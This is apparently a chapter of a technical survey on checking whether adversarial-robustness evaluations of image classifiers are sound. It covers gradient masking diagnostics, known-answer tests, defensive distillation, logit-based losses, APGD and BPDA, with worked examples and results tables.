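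In the published evaluation of thermometer encoding, a transfer attack beat the white-box attack, which was a sign that the white-box attack had failed. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel of 0.66 into 1111110000, so small changes to the pixel usually change nothing and the gradient is useless. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples built on an ordinary adversarially trained network. The white-box attack had therefore missed at least 13% of the images. This gap showed only the minimum size of the failure. Athalye and colleagues later measured 30% accuracy, which means the original attack had missed at least 50% of the images.

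### Measuring the attack's own run

Pintor and colleagues turned the search for failures into measurements that a program can make automatically. Besides an unbounded attack, they use five indicators:

| Indicator | Condition that raises it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is exactly zero at every pixel, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more on average very close to the image |
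| Silent success | the attack returns a correctly classified image after passing through a misclassified one |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total progress |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the substitute network but not the target |

For unstable predictions, they draw 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and compare the loss at each point, L(i), with the loss at the image, L(0):

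V = min( average of |L(0) − L(i)| / |L(0)|, 1 )

For incomplete optimisation, they record M(i), the lowest loss up to step i of an attack that tries to minimise its loss. After n steps, the measure is

D = |M(n) − M(n − 10)| / (max M − min M)

If the lowest loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last 10 steps, those steps account for 0.2 of the total drop of 4.0, so D is 5%. The attack was still making progress when it ended, so it needs more steps or larger ones.

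They check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before running the full attack, since either problem would make it pointless. The threshold for V hardly matters in their data, because the two defences with noisy losses had an average V of 0.41 and 1.00, while no other network averaged more than about 0.03.

They then repeated seven flawed evaluations on 100 images each and fixed the problems that the indicators had found:

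| Defence | Indicators raised | Original accuracy | Accuracy after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
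| Ensemble of diverse networks | incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | incomplete optimisation | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Network with a class for rejected inputs | incomplete optimisation | 75% | 3% |

Against k-winners-take-all, the original attack found and discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the images. Neither an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack nor an adversarially trained one with 48% triggered any of the indicators.

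These results are good evidence that the indicators catch familiar mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the indicators catch unfamiliar ones, because others had already broken most of the defences tested. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is raised.

Replacing the original attack with an automatic one didn't reliably solve the problem. APGD with cross-entropy left the distilled network at 99%, while APGD with Croce and Hein's logit-based loss reduced it to 0%. Cross-entropy did better on the detector, reducing it to 3%, compared with 68% for the logit-based loss. The logit-based loss also did worse on the network with a rejection class, because the gap between logits in its denominator became extremely small.

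Distillation is the case closest to the saturated networks of 2017, and most of the indicators failed to detect the problem there. V and D both averaged zero to five decimal places, lower than for the ordinary network, because a plateau looks stable and an attack that never moves looks converged. Only the unbounded attack and the test for unavailable gradients detected it. That test requires a gradient of exactly zero, so it misses the two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100, where one entry of the misleading gradient is non-zero.

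### Comparing the gradient with the measured loss

A finite-difference check tests whether the computed gradient is correct. It moves the input a short distance η in a direction d, then the same distance the other way, and compares the change in the loss with the slope that the gradient predicts:

[L(x + ηd) − L(x − ηd)] / 2η ≈ ⟨∇L, d⟩

In the original two-pixel classifier, raising the first pixel from 0.59 to 0.61 lowers the loss from 0.509 to 0.478. The measured slope is −1.56, which matches the gradient. The step η must be large enough to change the stored pixel value, since a 32-bit pixel at 0.6 doesn't move when η is 10⁻⁸.

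A finite-difference check is useful when the code returns a wrong gradient. In Goodfellow's example of a network that rounds its input pixels, the check can reveal a slope that backpropagation misses if its step is longer than the distance between rounding levels.

On a plateau, however, the measured slope and the computed entry can both be zero. With the logits multiplied by 100, the 32-bit loss is exactly 0 whether the first pixel is 0.59 or 0.61, so the measured slope for that pixel is 0. The computed entry is also 0, so the check finds no error, but this agreement shows only that the loss is flat at this scale. With η = 0.08, the measured slope is about −0.000014, and its sign correctly indicates darkening the pixel. But a step of 0.08 uses most of the 0.1 budget, so the check is then a small search for adversarial examples.

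Applying the check to the logits can locate the problem. Over the same interval from 0.59 to 0.61, A's lead grows from 41 to 49, a slope of 400. The pixel still affects the logits, so the flatness must come from the softmax and the loss. If saturated hidden units were the cause, the logits could be flat too.

### Defences that pass the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking. Many later papers still treated the absence of all five as evidence that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that do this and gives a counterexample.

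Their counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. The defence shows none of the five signs according to its original paper, a result Popovic and colleagues relied on without rerunning the checks. They trained a 50-layer network on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with 10-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. All 16 noisy networks in their experiments did worse under the averaged attack than the matching network without noise.

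Such a defence could pass because a noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so PGD beats FGSM and a larger budget still helps. The noise weakens both attacks, and comparing them doesn't show by how much.

A noise-free gradient can also mislead an attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If they point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one.

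Suppose an input has a single pixel. Brightening it lowers the true logit at a rate of 3, while darkening it raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss has a slope of 3 − 1 = 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. If the true logit soon levels off, the attack gets stuck at the edge of the budget with the label unchanged. Darkening the pixel might have succeeded if the wrong logit had kept rising. A finite-difference check would not reveal this failure, because the gradient is correct.

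Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients in four defences for CIFAR-10 and ran all five checks on them. PGD beat FGSM, transfer attacks and SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random points per image revealed no adversarial example. Even the unbounded attack broke every image. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255, where "separated" means that the attack first follows the two terms of the loss one at a time:

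| Defence | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | SPSA, separated | PGD, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.9% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 59.7% | 45.1% |
| Feature scattering | 77.4% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 54.4% | 42.2% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 72.7% | 59.9% | 62.1% | 51.2% | 39.9% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 71.1% | 61.0% | 64.0% | not reported | 39.4% |

If the checklist's black-box sign is absent, that may just mean that the black-box attack was weak, as the SPSA columns show. On the same networks, SPSA does worse than PGD with the usual loss but beats it by 9 to 14 points with the separated loss, so the sign appears only with the separated loss.

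More computation didn't close the gap either. The adversarial interpolation network still had 70.7% accuracy after 100 restarts of 400 steps. AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy further than the separated attack did, to 36.5%.

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under the separated attack barely changed, from 44.7% to 44.5%.

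### A recent case from spiking networks

The checklist is still in use. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for spiking networks. Each unit in these networks sends a pulse when its accumulated input, the membrane potential, crosses a threshold. A pulse is all or nothing, so the true slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Training and attacks therefore use a surrogate gradient, an artificial slope that is non-zero only near the threshold.

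The defence penalises the share of membrane potentials that fall within this range. If the potentials, measured from the threshold, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the range extends a distance γ on either side, the penalty is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ) / σ) − Φ((μ − γ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like the saturation penalty of 2017, it rewards a network for moving its units to where the computed slope is zero.

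On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 7-step PGD at 8/255 was 20.6%, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method without adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues report passing all five checklist items and argue that the robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients. They also note that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones.

Some of the improvement may be real. On CIFAR-100, the network kept 53.0% accuracy under Gaussian noise, a test that uses no gradients, compared with 24.7% for a baseline. But resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation.

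Other results give reason for doubt. The penalty lowered the mean of the potentials and increased their spread. With a mean of 0 and γ = 1, increasing σ from 1 to 10 cuts Ω from 68% to 8%. A higher gain alone can cause such a drop, and for a single time step it doesn't change the distance to the threshold. Measured accuracy also depends on how the attacker approximates the gradient. Under FGSM on CIFAR-100, it was 34.5% with one approximation and 21.3% with another.

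Passing the checklist does little to resolve these doubts. FGSM and PGD use the same surrogate gradient, so masking can weaken both. The black-box attack used examples from a substitute network without the penalty, and these may transfer poorly even if the target is easy to fool. A robust network would be expected to pass these checks, but the defences that Popovic, Ma and their colleagues examined passed them too.

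## Would the attack find an adversarial example known to exist?

A more direct check is to run the attack on a problem where an adversarial example is known to exist. If the attack fails this known-answer test, it must be too weak, because robustness can't explain the failure. A success shows only that the attack can solve the test problem, and the real one may be harder.

The test also helps to work out how much a failure on the real problem is worth. Suppose an attack finds an existing adversarial example with probability s. It always fails on an image that has none, and it fails with probability 1 − s on an image that has one. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the image has no adversarial example by

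1 / (1 − s)

Suppose the attack finds an existing adversarial example with probability s. A failed search then raises even odds that none exists to 20 to 1 if s is 0.95, but only to 1.04 to 1 if s is 0.04, which is almost no evidence. A known-answer test estimates s if its adversarial examples are about as hard to find as natural ones.

### Removing the distance limit

The simplest known-answer test is the unbounded attack. If every pixel can take any value, the search region contains real images of every class, so some input in it must have a different label. Pintor and colleagues made this test their sixth indicator. They run the attack without a distance limit on ten images and raise the indicator if it fails on at least one. The table compares the results for seven flawed evaluations with the amount by which each had overstated robust accuracy:

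| Defence | Unbounded failures out of 10 | Minimum overstatement of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 10 | 94 points |
| Network with a class for rejected inputs | 10 | 72 points |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 8 | 76 points |
| k-winners-take-all | 4 | 58 points |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 3 | 48 points |
| Random input transformations | 0 | 32 points |
| JPEG compression | 0 | 73 points |

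The last two rows show that a pass can be weak evidence that an attack works. The attack on the JPEG defence did not trigger the indicator, yet it had missed adversarial examples for at least 73% of the images. Ten images are also a small sample, since an attack that fails on a tenth of all images has a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six published defences that nobody had shown to be broken. APGD without a distance limit failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call the robustness evaluations of all six unreliable. That is a fair judgement of the attack, but it doesn't show how far the measured accuracies are from the true ones, because an attack can get stuck on the way to a distant image and still search a small ball well.

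The reverse can happen too, as in the two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100. PGD with a budget of 0.1 got stuck at (0.6, 0.6) because rounding had removed the gradient for the first pixel. Without a distance limit, PGD keeps brightening the second pixel until A's lead is small enough for the missing gradient to return. It then succeeds, so it passes the unbounded test even though it misses the adversarial example within the budget of 0.1.

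Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the perturbation budget, but this wouldn't expose the problem either. When PGD starts from the original image, it fails at every budget up to about 0.14 and succeeds at larger ones. The curve rises with the budget, as it should, but the decision boundary appears to be almost twice as far away as its true distance of 0.075.

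Researchers still report unbounded results. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) introduces an attack on classifiers whose inputs list which features a program has. In one result, the attack succeeded on 36.34% of samples with fewer than 10 changed features, on 89.79% with up to 50, and on 94.56% with no limit. If an attack may add or remove any feature, it could copy the features of a harmless program, so the remaining 5.44% would be failures of the attack. If it may only add features, it might be unable to reach a harmless combination, and we would not know whether those samples have adversarial examples.

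### The 2017 run as a known-answer test

Nayebi and Ganguli unintentionally ran such a test when they tried for 30 million iterations to turn a 3 into a 7. Their update rule has no distance limit, so any image the network labelled 7 would have counted as a success.

The test set contained images of a 7 that the attacked network labelled correctly. The paper's saturated sigmoid network classified 97.01% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, its ReLU network 95.24%, and its convolutional network 99.33%. The paper doesn't specify which network was attacked for 30 million iterations, but the argument works for all three. The test set contains 1,028 images of a 7, and the ReLU network, the least accurate of the three, made only 476 errors. Even if all of those errors had been on 7s, it would still have labelled 552 of them correctly.

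Nayebi and Ganguli already had such an image for the sigmoid network. It was the 7 at the end of the straight line they used to study the network's geometry, and a single step to it would have produced the label Adam failed to reach.

The attack therefore failed because of the optimiser. Keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 would not change this conclusion, because real 7s meet that limit. An unreported limit in the code on the image's distance from its starting point would change it, and could also explain why that distance levelled off. But the paper describes no such limit for its iterative attacks.

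The same argument applies to L-BFGS. It succeeded 5 times out of a possible 90 from the most confident images, which would put s at about 0.06. L-BFGS always succeeded on the ordinary network, so the code worked and the problem arose only when the network was saturated. A known-answer test therefore has to use the network in question, or one that is difficult to attack for the same reasons.

None of this shows that a small adversarial perturbation existed. The nearest input labelled 7 could have been a recognisable 7, with some pixels changed from black to white. The network could have been robust at the 0.25 budget used for FGSM, and the optimiser would still have failed to find the distant 7s. The evidence for small perturbations comes from Brendel and Bethge's attack on their replicated networks.

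### Planting an adversarial example inside the ball

A more relevant test would place the known answer within the original budget. Zimmermann and colleagues do this with their binarisation test, which turns the network into a two-class classifier with a planted adversarial example. They build a new classifier for each test image:

1. They remove the network's last layer, the linear readout that computes the logits, and keep all the earlier layers unchanged. These layers form the feature extractor.
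2. They sample points around the image. Most are inner points, which stay a little way inside the edge of the epsilon-ball, and at least one is a boundary point exactly on the edge.
3. They compute the features of all these points and train a new linear readout to give the image and the inner points one label and the boundary points the other. The readout must separate the two groups perfectly. If it can't, they skip the image.
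4. They rescale the new readout's weights so that its logits cover about the same range as the original network's.
5. They run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the test image. The test score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example within the budget.
6. They also try random points from the ball, roughly as many as the attack's queries to the network, and record how often this finds an adversarial example.

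Each boundary point is an adversarial example by construction, since it lies within the budget and has a different label from the image. The attack succeeds if it finds that point or any other input with the same label as that point.

The fourth step matters for saturated networks because a new readout with much smaller logits might not saturate the softmax. An attack could then pass the test and still fail on the original network.

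Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, a budget of 8/255. Each image had 999 inner points and one boundary point, which they chose from the corners of the box to make it harder to find. For the random search, they drew 200 points from inside the box and 200 from its corners. An attack needed a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

### Results for thirteen defences

They applied the test to thirteen published defences, using both the original attack and a stronger one that had substantially lowered the defence's measured accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues report these results:

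| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | failed | passed |
| Thermometer encoding | failed | passed |
| Teacher-guided training | failed | passed |
| Error-correcting output codes | failed | passed |
| Fixed class prototypes | failed | passed |
| Separation of classes in the hidden layers | failed | failed |
| Mixing the input with other images | failed | failed |
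| Adversarial interpolation | failed | failed |
| Feature scattering | passed | passed |
| Ensemble of mixed-precision networks | passed | passed |
| Detector based on statistical tests | failed | passed |
| Detector based on planted weaknesses | failed | failed |
| Detector based on feature attribution | failed | passed |

Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed the test. Researchers had already broken most of the defences these attacks targeted, so the test mainly confirmed what was known. The more convincing evidence comes from two defences that nobody had broken before.

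For one defence, the teacher-guided training method, the original attack scored 0.04. It found an adversarial example for about 20 of the 512 images, although all of them had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a bug. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to its units using running averages. The code kept updating those averages during the attack, so the network kept changing. Freezing the averages and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

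The other was the detector based on feature attribution, which examines how individual features contribute to the network's output. Defences with detectors need two versions of the test, because a successful attack must fool the classifier without being rejected by the detector. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. But the detector was tuned for the original task and may rarely reject anything in the new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test. The inverted version therefore plants an example that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected example.

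The original attack on this detector scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also tried to match the features of a harmless image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The binarisation test also detected a problem that the five signs of gradient masking did not reveal. Ma and colleagues found none of those signs in adversarial interpolation, among other defences, even though PGD greatly overstated its robustness. The original attack on this defence failed the test.

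According to the paper's abstract, the stronger attacks pass the test, but four of them failed it. These four had already lowered measured accuracy substantially, so an attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

### Why two flawed evaluations passed

The mixed-precision ensemble passed the binarisation test because the attack itself worked but the evaluation used it incorrectly. The code pushed each image away from the label the network predicted, instead of away from the true label. If the network had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The test can't detect this bug because its new classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels always match.

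Feature scattering passed because the test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower this figure further even with 9,999 inner points per image. They suspect that many more points would lower it. The evaluation was still flawed, because Ma and colleagues' separated attack broke far more images than PGD did.

Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout must give the original label to more of the ball, while adding boundary points makes it easier by planting more adversarial examples. The test also gets harder if the readout's decision boundary is moved closer to the planted example, because this leaves a smaller region for the attack to find.

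The last of these adjustments can distinguish between attacks, as it did for the defence that separates classes in the hidden layers. As the decision boundary moved closer to the planted example, the scores of PGD, APGD and random search fell, while that of an attack called FAB stayed at 1.0. FAB had also been the strongest attack against the real defence, leaving it with 0.71% accuracy, compared with 8.16% for APGD and 32.32% for the original PGD attack.

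A test is also too hard if the planted example is harder to find than a natural one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack scores nearly 1, then comparing its score with random search. This procedure selects a setting that favours the attack, so a near-perfect score means little unless random search does much worse. The attack fails the test if it never scores near 1 or does no better than random search.

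### When the planted example is easier to find

Even a large advantage over random search doesn't show that the planted example is as hard to find as a natural one. Replacing the original readout with the new one also removes any difficulty that the original caused.

The two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100 shows how this can happen. We can treat the two pixels as its features and plant an adversarial example at (0.5, 0.6), where the original network already has one. A suitable readout computes the score

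s = 231 · (u − v + 0.095)

and uses s/2 as the logit for the original label and −s/2 as the logit for the other. At the image, the original label leads by 45, as in the original network. At the planted point, s is about −1, so the label flips. All inner points within 95% of the budget keep the original label.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's entry in the gradient again rounds to zero. But the other logit now depends on both pixels, so its entry still makes PGD darken the first and brighten the second. PGD reaches (0.5, 0.6) and passes the test, whereas it never reached that point on the original network with the same lead and budget. With only two pixels, random search would easily find the corner too, but the difference between the two gradients doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

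Saturated networks may be especially prone to this problem. Nayebi and Ganguli applied their saturation penalty to the last layer as well, and the binarisation test replaces that layer. Matching the range of the logits restores their scale, but not how they depend on the features.

The test also assumes that the original readout is linear, as it is in most standard networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble of readouts and to a classifier that compares features with fixed prototypes. They expect that a nearest-neighbour classifier would also need its own version, and that some classifiers based on generative models might not allow one. They advise researchers who propose a defence to design their own tests where this one doesn't fit.

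### When saturated features can't be separated

Saturation in the hidden layers can prevent the test from running. The readout has to separate the boundary points from the inner points by their features, and saturated units may give all these points the same features.

The 100-input sigmoid unit with a gain of 100 is an extreme case. Its input at the image is 200, and its switching point lies well within a budget of 0.3. But moving to a random corner of the box typically changes the unit's input by only about 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output is exactly 1 until the input falls below about 17, and fewer than one corner in a billion lowers it that far. If the unit's output is the only feature, it has the same value at the inner and boundary points, so no readout can separate them and the test skips the image.

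Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for the defence that mixes the input with other images, and they attribute the skips to that defence's randomness. But none of the thirteen defences they tested used a saturation penalty like the one from 2017. In a heavily saturated network, the test could skip many images and leave a score based mostly on the images that saturate it least, which are likely to be the easiest to attack. Reports of the score therefore need to include the share of images skipped.

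Inseparable features don't show that the image is robust either. The features could be constant throughout the ball or, as with the 100-input unit, change only in a region too small for random sampling to find.

The unbounded attack doesn't have this limitation, because its known answers are real images from other classes. Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks produced very different hidden outputs for images of different digits, even though small changes to a single image may have had almost no effect on those outputs. For networks like these, the unbounded attack can still show that the optimiser has failed when there is no adversarial example to plant for the binarisation test.

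## Which attacks work when the gradient has vanished?

Which attack works depends on where the gradient vanishes. If the softmax is saturated but the logits still change with the pixels, a different loss is enough. If the hidden units are flat, the logits may not change either, and the attacker has to replace the units' slopes or search without a gradient.

### How defensive distillation enlarged the logits

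Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known defence that saturates the softmax. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T during training:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

A first network learns the task at a high temperature T. Its probabilities then serve as labels for a second network of the same design, which trains at the same temperature but runs at T = 1. Because the softmax divides the logits by T during training, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual, and they stay that large at T = 1.

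In the original tests of defensive distillation, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the fall to gradients that were smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, which now looks like a description of gradient masking. They also found that the attack had to modify about 800% more input features on one network, but this figure is only an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted FGSM.

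Carlini and Wagner (2016) soon broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They rebuilt it on MNIST with T = 100 and found that the average sum of the absolute logits had risen from 5.8 to 482. Papernot and colleagues had used an attack that changes a few pixels completely. Carlini and Wagner modified it, mainly by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient, and also simplified how it chooses pixels. Its success rate at producing a chosen wrong label rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 changed pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

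*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version of the defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original.

### Attacking the difference of logits

Bypassing the softmax isn't always enough. An earlier version of the pixel attack used the gradients of the logits and still failed against distillation, because it treated changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raised the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack left that pixel alone, even though the least likely class had no chance of being predicted. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant differences along with the relevant ones.

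In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a longer paper that followed, Carlini and Wagner used a loss that compares the target class t only with its strongest rival:

loss = max( max z(i) − z(t), −κ ), where the inner maximum covers all i other than t

The attacker lowers this loss until the target class leads every other class by κ. High confidence doesn't shrink the gradient, as with the logit difference used on the ballot classifiers.

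They isolated the effect of the softmax in one comparison on an ordinary MNIST network. They minimised the same expression, with κ = 0, computed first from the probabilities and then from the logits. For randomly chosen targets, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with probabilities and 100% of the time with logits. For the hardest targets, it succeeded 18% of the time with probabilities and 100% with logits. So a saturating loss can weaken an attack even on an undefended network.

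The logit attack's success on every image for the distilled networks says little without the size of the changes, because the attack had no fixed budget. These are the average distances for randomly chosen targets:

| Data and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, max norm | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 0.013 | 0.023 |

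Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. The MNIST results support this better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the distances nearly doubled but remained small. Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature on MNIST. Raising it from 1 to 5 and then to 100 had cut the original attack's success rate from 91% to 24% and then to 0.5%, but the distances found by the logit attack had practically no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

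Dividing the logits by T didn't make FGSM work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner say they don't know why. Targeted FGSM, which takes a single step, is a weak attack even without distillation. On their ordinary MNIST network, it reached a random target only 42% of the time, even when they searched for the best step size.

### Dividing the logits in the two-pixel example

The two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100 shows what the division repairs. At the starting image (0.6, 0.5), the logits are 240 for A and 195 for B. The table shows the effect of dividing both by a constant before taking the softmax:

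| Divisor | A's lead | Probability of B | A's entry in the 32-bit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

With a divisor of 10, the gradient at the pixels is about (−0.44, 0.22). PGD therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, and two steps of 0.06 take the input to the corner at (0.5, 0.6). The undivided logits there are 200 and 215, so the original classifier labels the input B. With a divisor of 2, A's lead is still above 16.6, so A's entry still rounds to zero and PGD gets stuck.

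A very large divisor causes a different problem when there are many classes. It makes the probabilities almost equal, so in a ten-class network the gradient raises all nine wrong logits by similar amounts instead of mainly raising the largest of them.

Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at a budget of 0.031. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits doesn't change any predicted labels, but it was enough to bring the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value.

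### Losses that ignore the scale

To avoid choosing a divisor, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −[z(y) − max z(i)] / [z(first) − z(third)]

The maximum covers the wrong classes, and "first" and "third" mean the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 240, 195 and 100 and the first class correct, the loss is −45/140, or about −0.32. Dividing all three logits by 100 or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the loss.

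In Croce and Hein's comparison across networks, the plain logit difference did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Scale alone can't explain this, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which a constant factor doesn't change. Maximising DLR also moves the attack towards points where the second logit is close to the first and well above the third, so the attack concentrates on one rival class. DLR couldn't be used on the two-class ballot classifiers, though, because its denominator needs a third logit.

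Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step:

loss = L(t · z / Δ, y)

Here Δ is the current gap between the two highest logits, which the code treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Rescaling always makes this gap equal to t. An earlier version of the loss fixed t at 1. The 2025 version chooses the t that maximises the factor multiplying the difference between the top two logits, which minimises the relative size of rounding errors. With two classes and a correctly classified input, this factor is proportional to t / (1 + exp(t)), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. With nine rival classes that have equal logits, the best t is about 2.1.

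They compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum. The table gives robust accuracy for three of their networks, with the published AutoAttack result for comparison:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Rescaled | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
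| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The first defence is apparently the one Croce and Hein used to test their divisors. The rescaled loss lowered its measured accuracy by 39 points, and the much simpler logit difference did just as well. On every other network, rescaling gained less than 4 points over cross-entropy. Choosing t at every step instead of fixing it at 1 gained at most 0.2 points and did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks.

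Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the first row. The smaller gains in the other rows could also arise because rescaling changes the weights of the rival classes, which would matter even in exact arithmetic. The third row shows that an attack with a better loss can still fall far short of the best known result.

### Auto-PGD

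Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, addresses a different problem, a badly chosen step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and reviews progress at fixed points, the first three of which are steps 22, 41 and 57 in a 100-step run. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the ball with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones.

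With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks trained for robustness in the max norm. With the DLR loss, it did so on 35. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask gradients, against which PGD did best with extremely large fixed steps.

Where a saturated network's loss is flat, no step raises it, so APGD keeps halving the step size, even though longer steps might have reached the edge of the flat region. If the gradient is exactly zero, the step size makes no difference.

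### Smooth substitutes for flat units

None of these losses helps when saturated hidden units block the gradient from reaching the pixels. Athalye and colleagues address this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real network, but the backward pass replaces the slope of the flat or step-like layer with the slope of a smooth function. The reduced-gain gradient that Brendel and Bethge used on saturated sigmoids follows the same idea.

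The simplest substitute is the identity function, which passes the gradient through a layer unchanged. It suits defences that alter the image only slightly before classifying it, such as JPEG compression. For thermometer encoding with ten levels, Athalye and colleagues replaced the k-th binary digit of a pixel x with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66, this function has a slope of 1 for the first six digits and 0 for the last four. The substitute is crude, but an attack using it reduced accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015, about half the budget in the defence's own evaluation.

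Substituted gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so an attack that uses them often needs more iterations. The attack also works better if it keeps the real forward pass and uses the smooth function only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

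A poor substitute can send the attack the wrong way. Suppose a network has one pixel, u = 0.6, and two step units. The first outputs 1 if u is above 0.65, the second outputs 1 if u is above 0.1, and both output 0 otherwise. The true class's lead is

−a₁ + 2a₂ − 1.5

At the start a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1, so the lead is 0.5. Brightening the pixel by just over 0.05 switches the first unit on and changes the label. But with the identity as the substitute, the slope of the lead is −1 + 2 = 1, so the attack darkens the pixel. With a budget of 0.1, it can only darken the pixel to 0.5, which is far from the second unit's switching point, so it fails.

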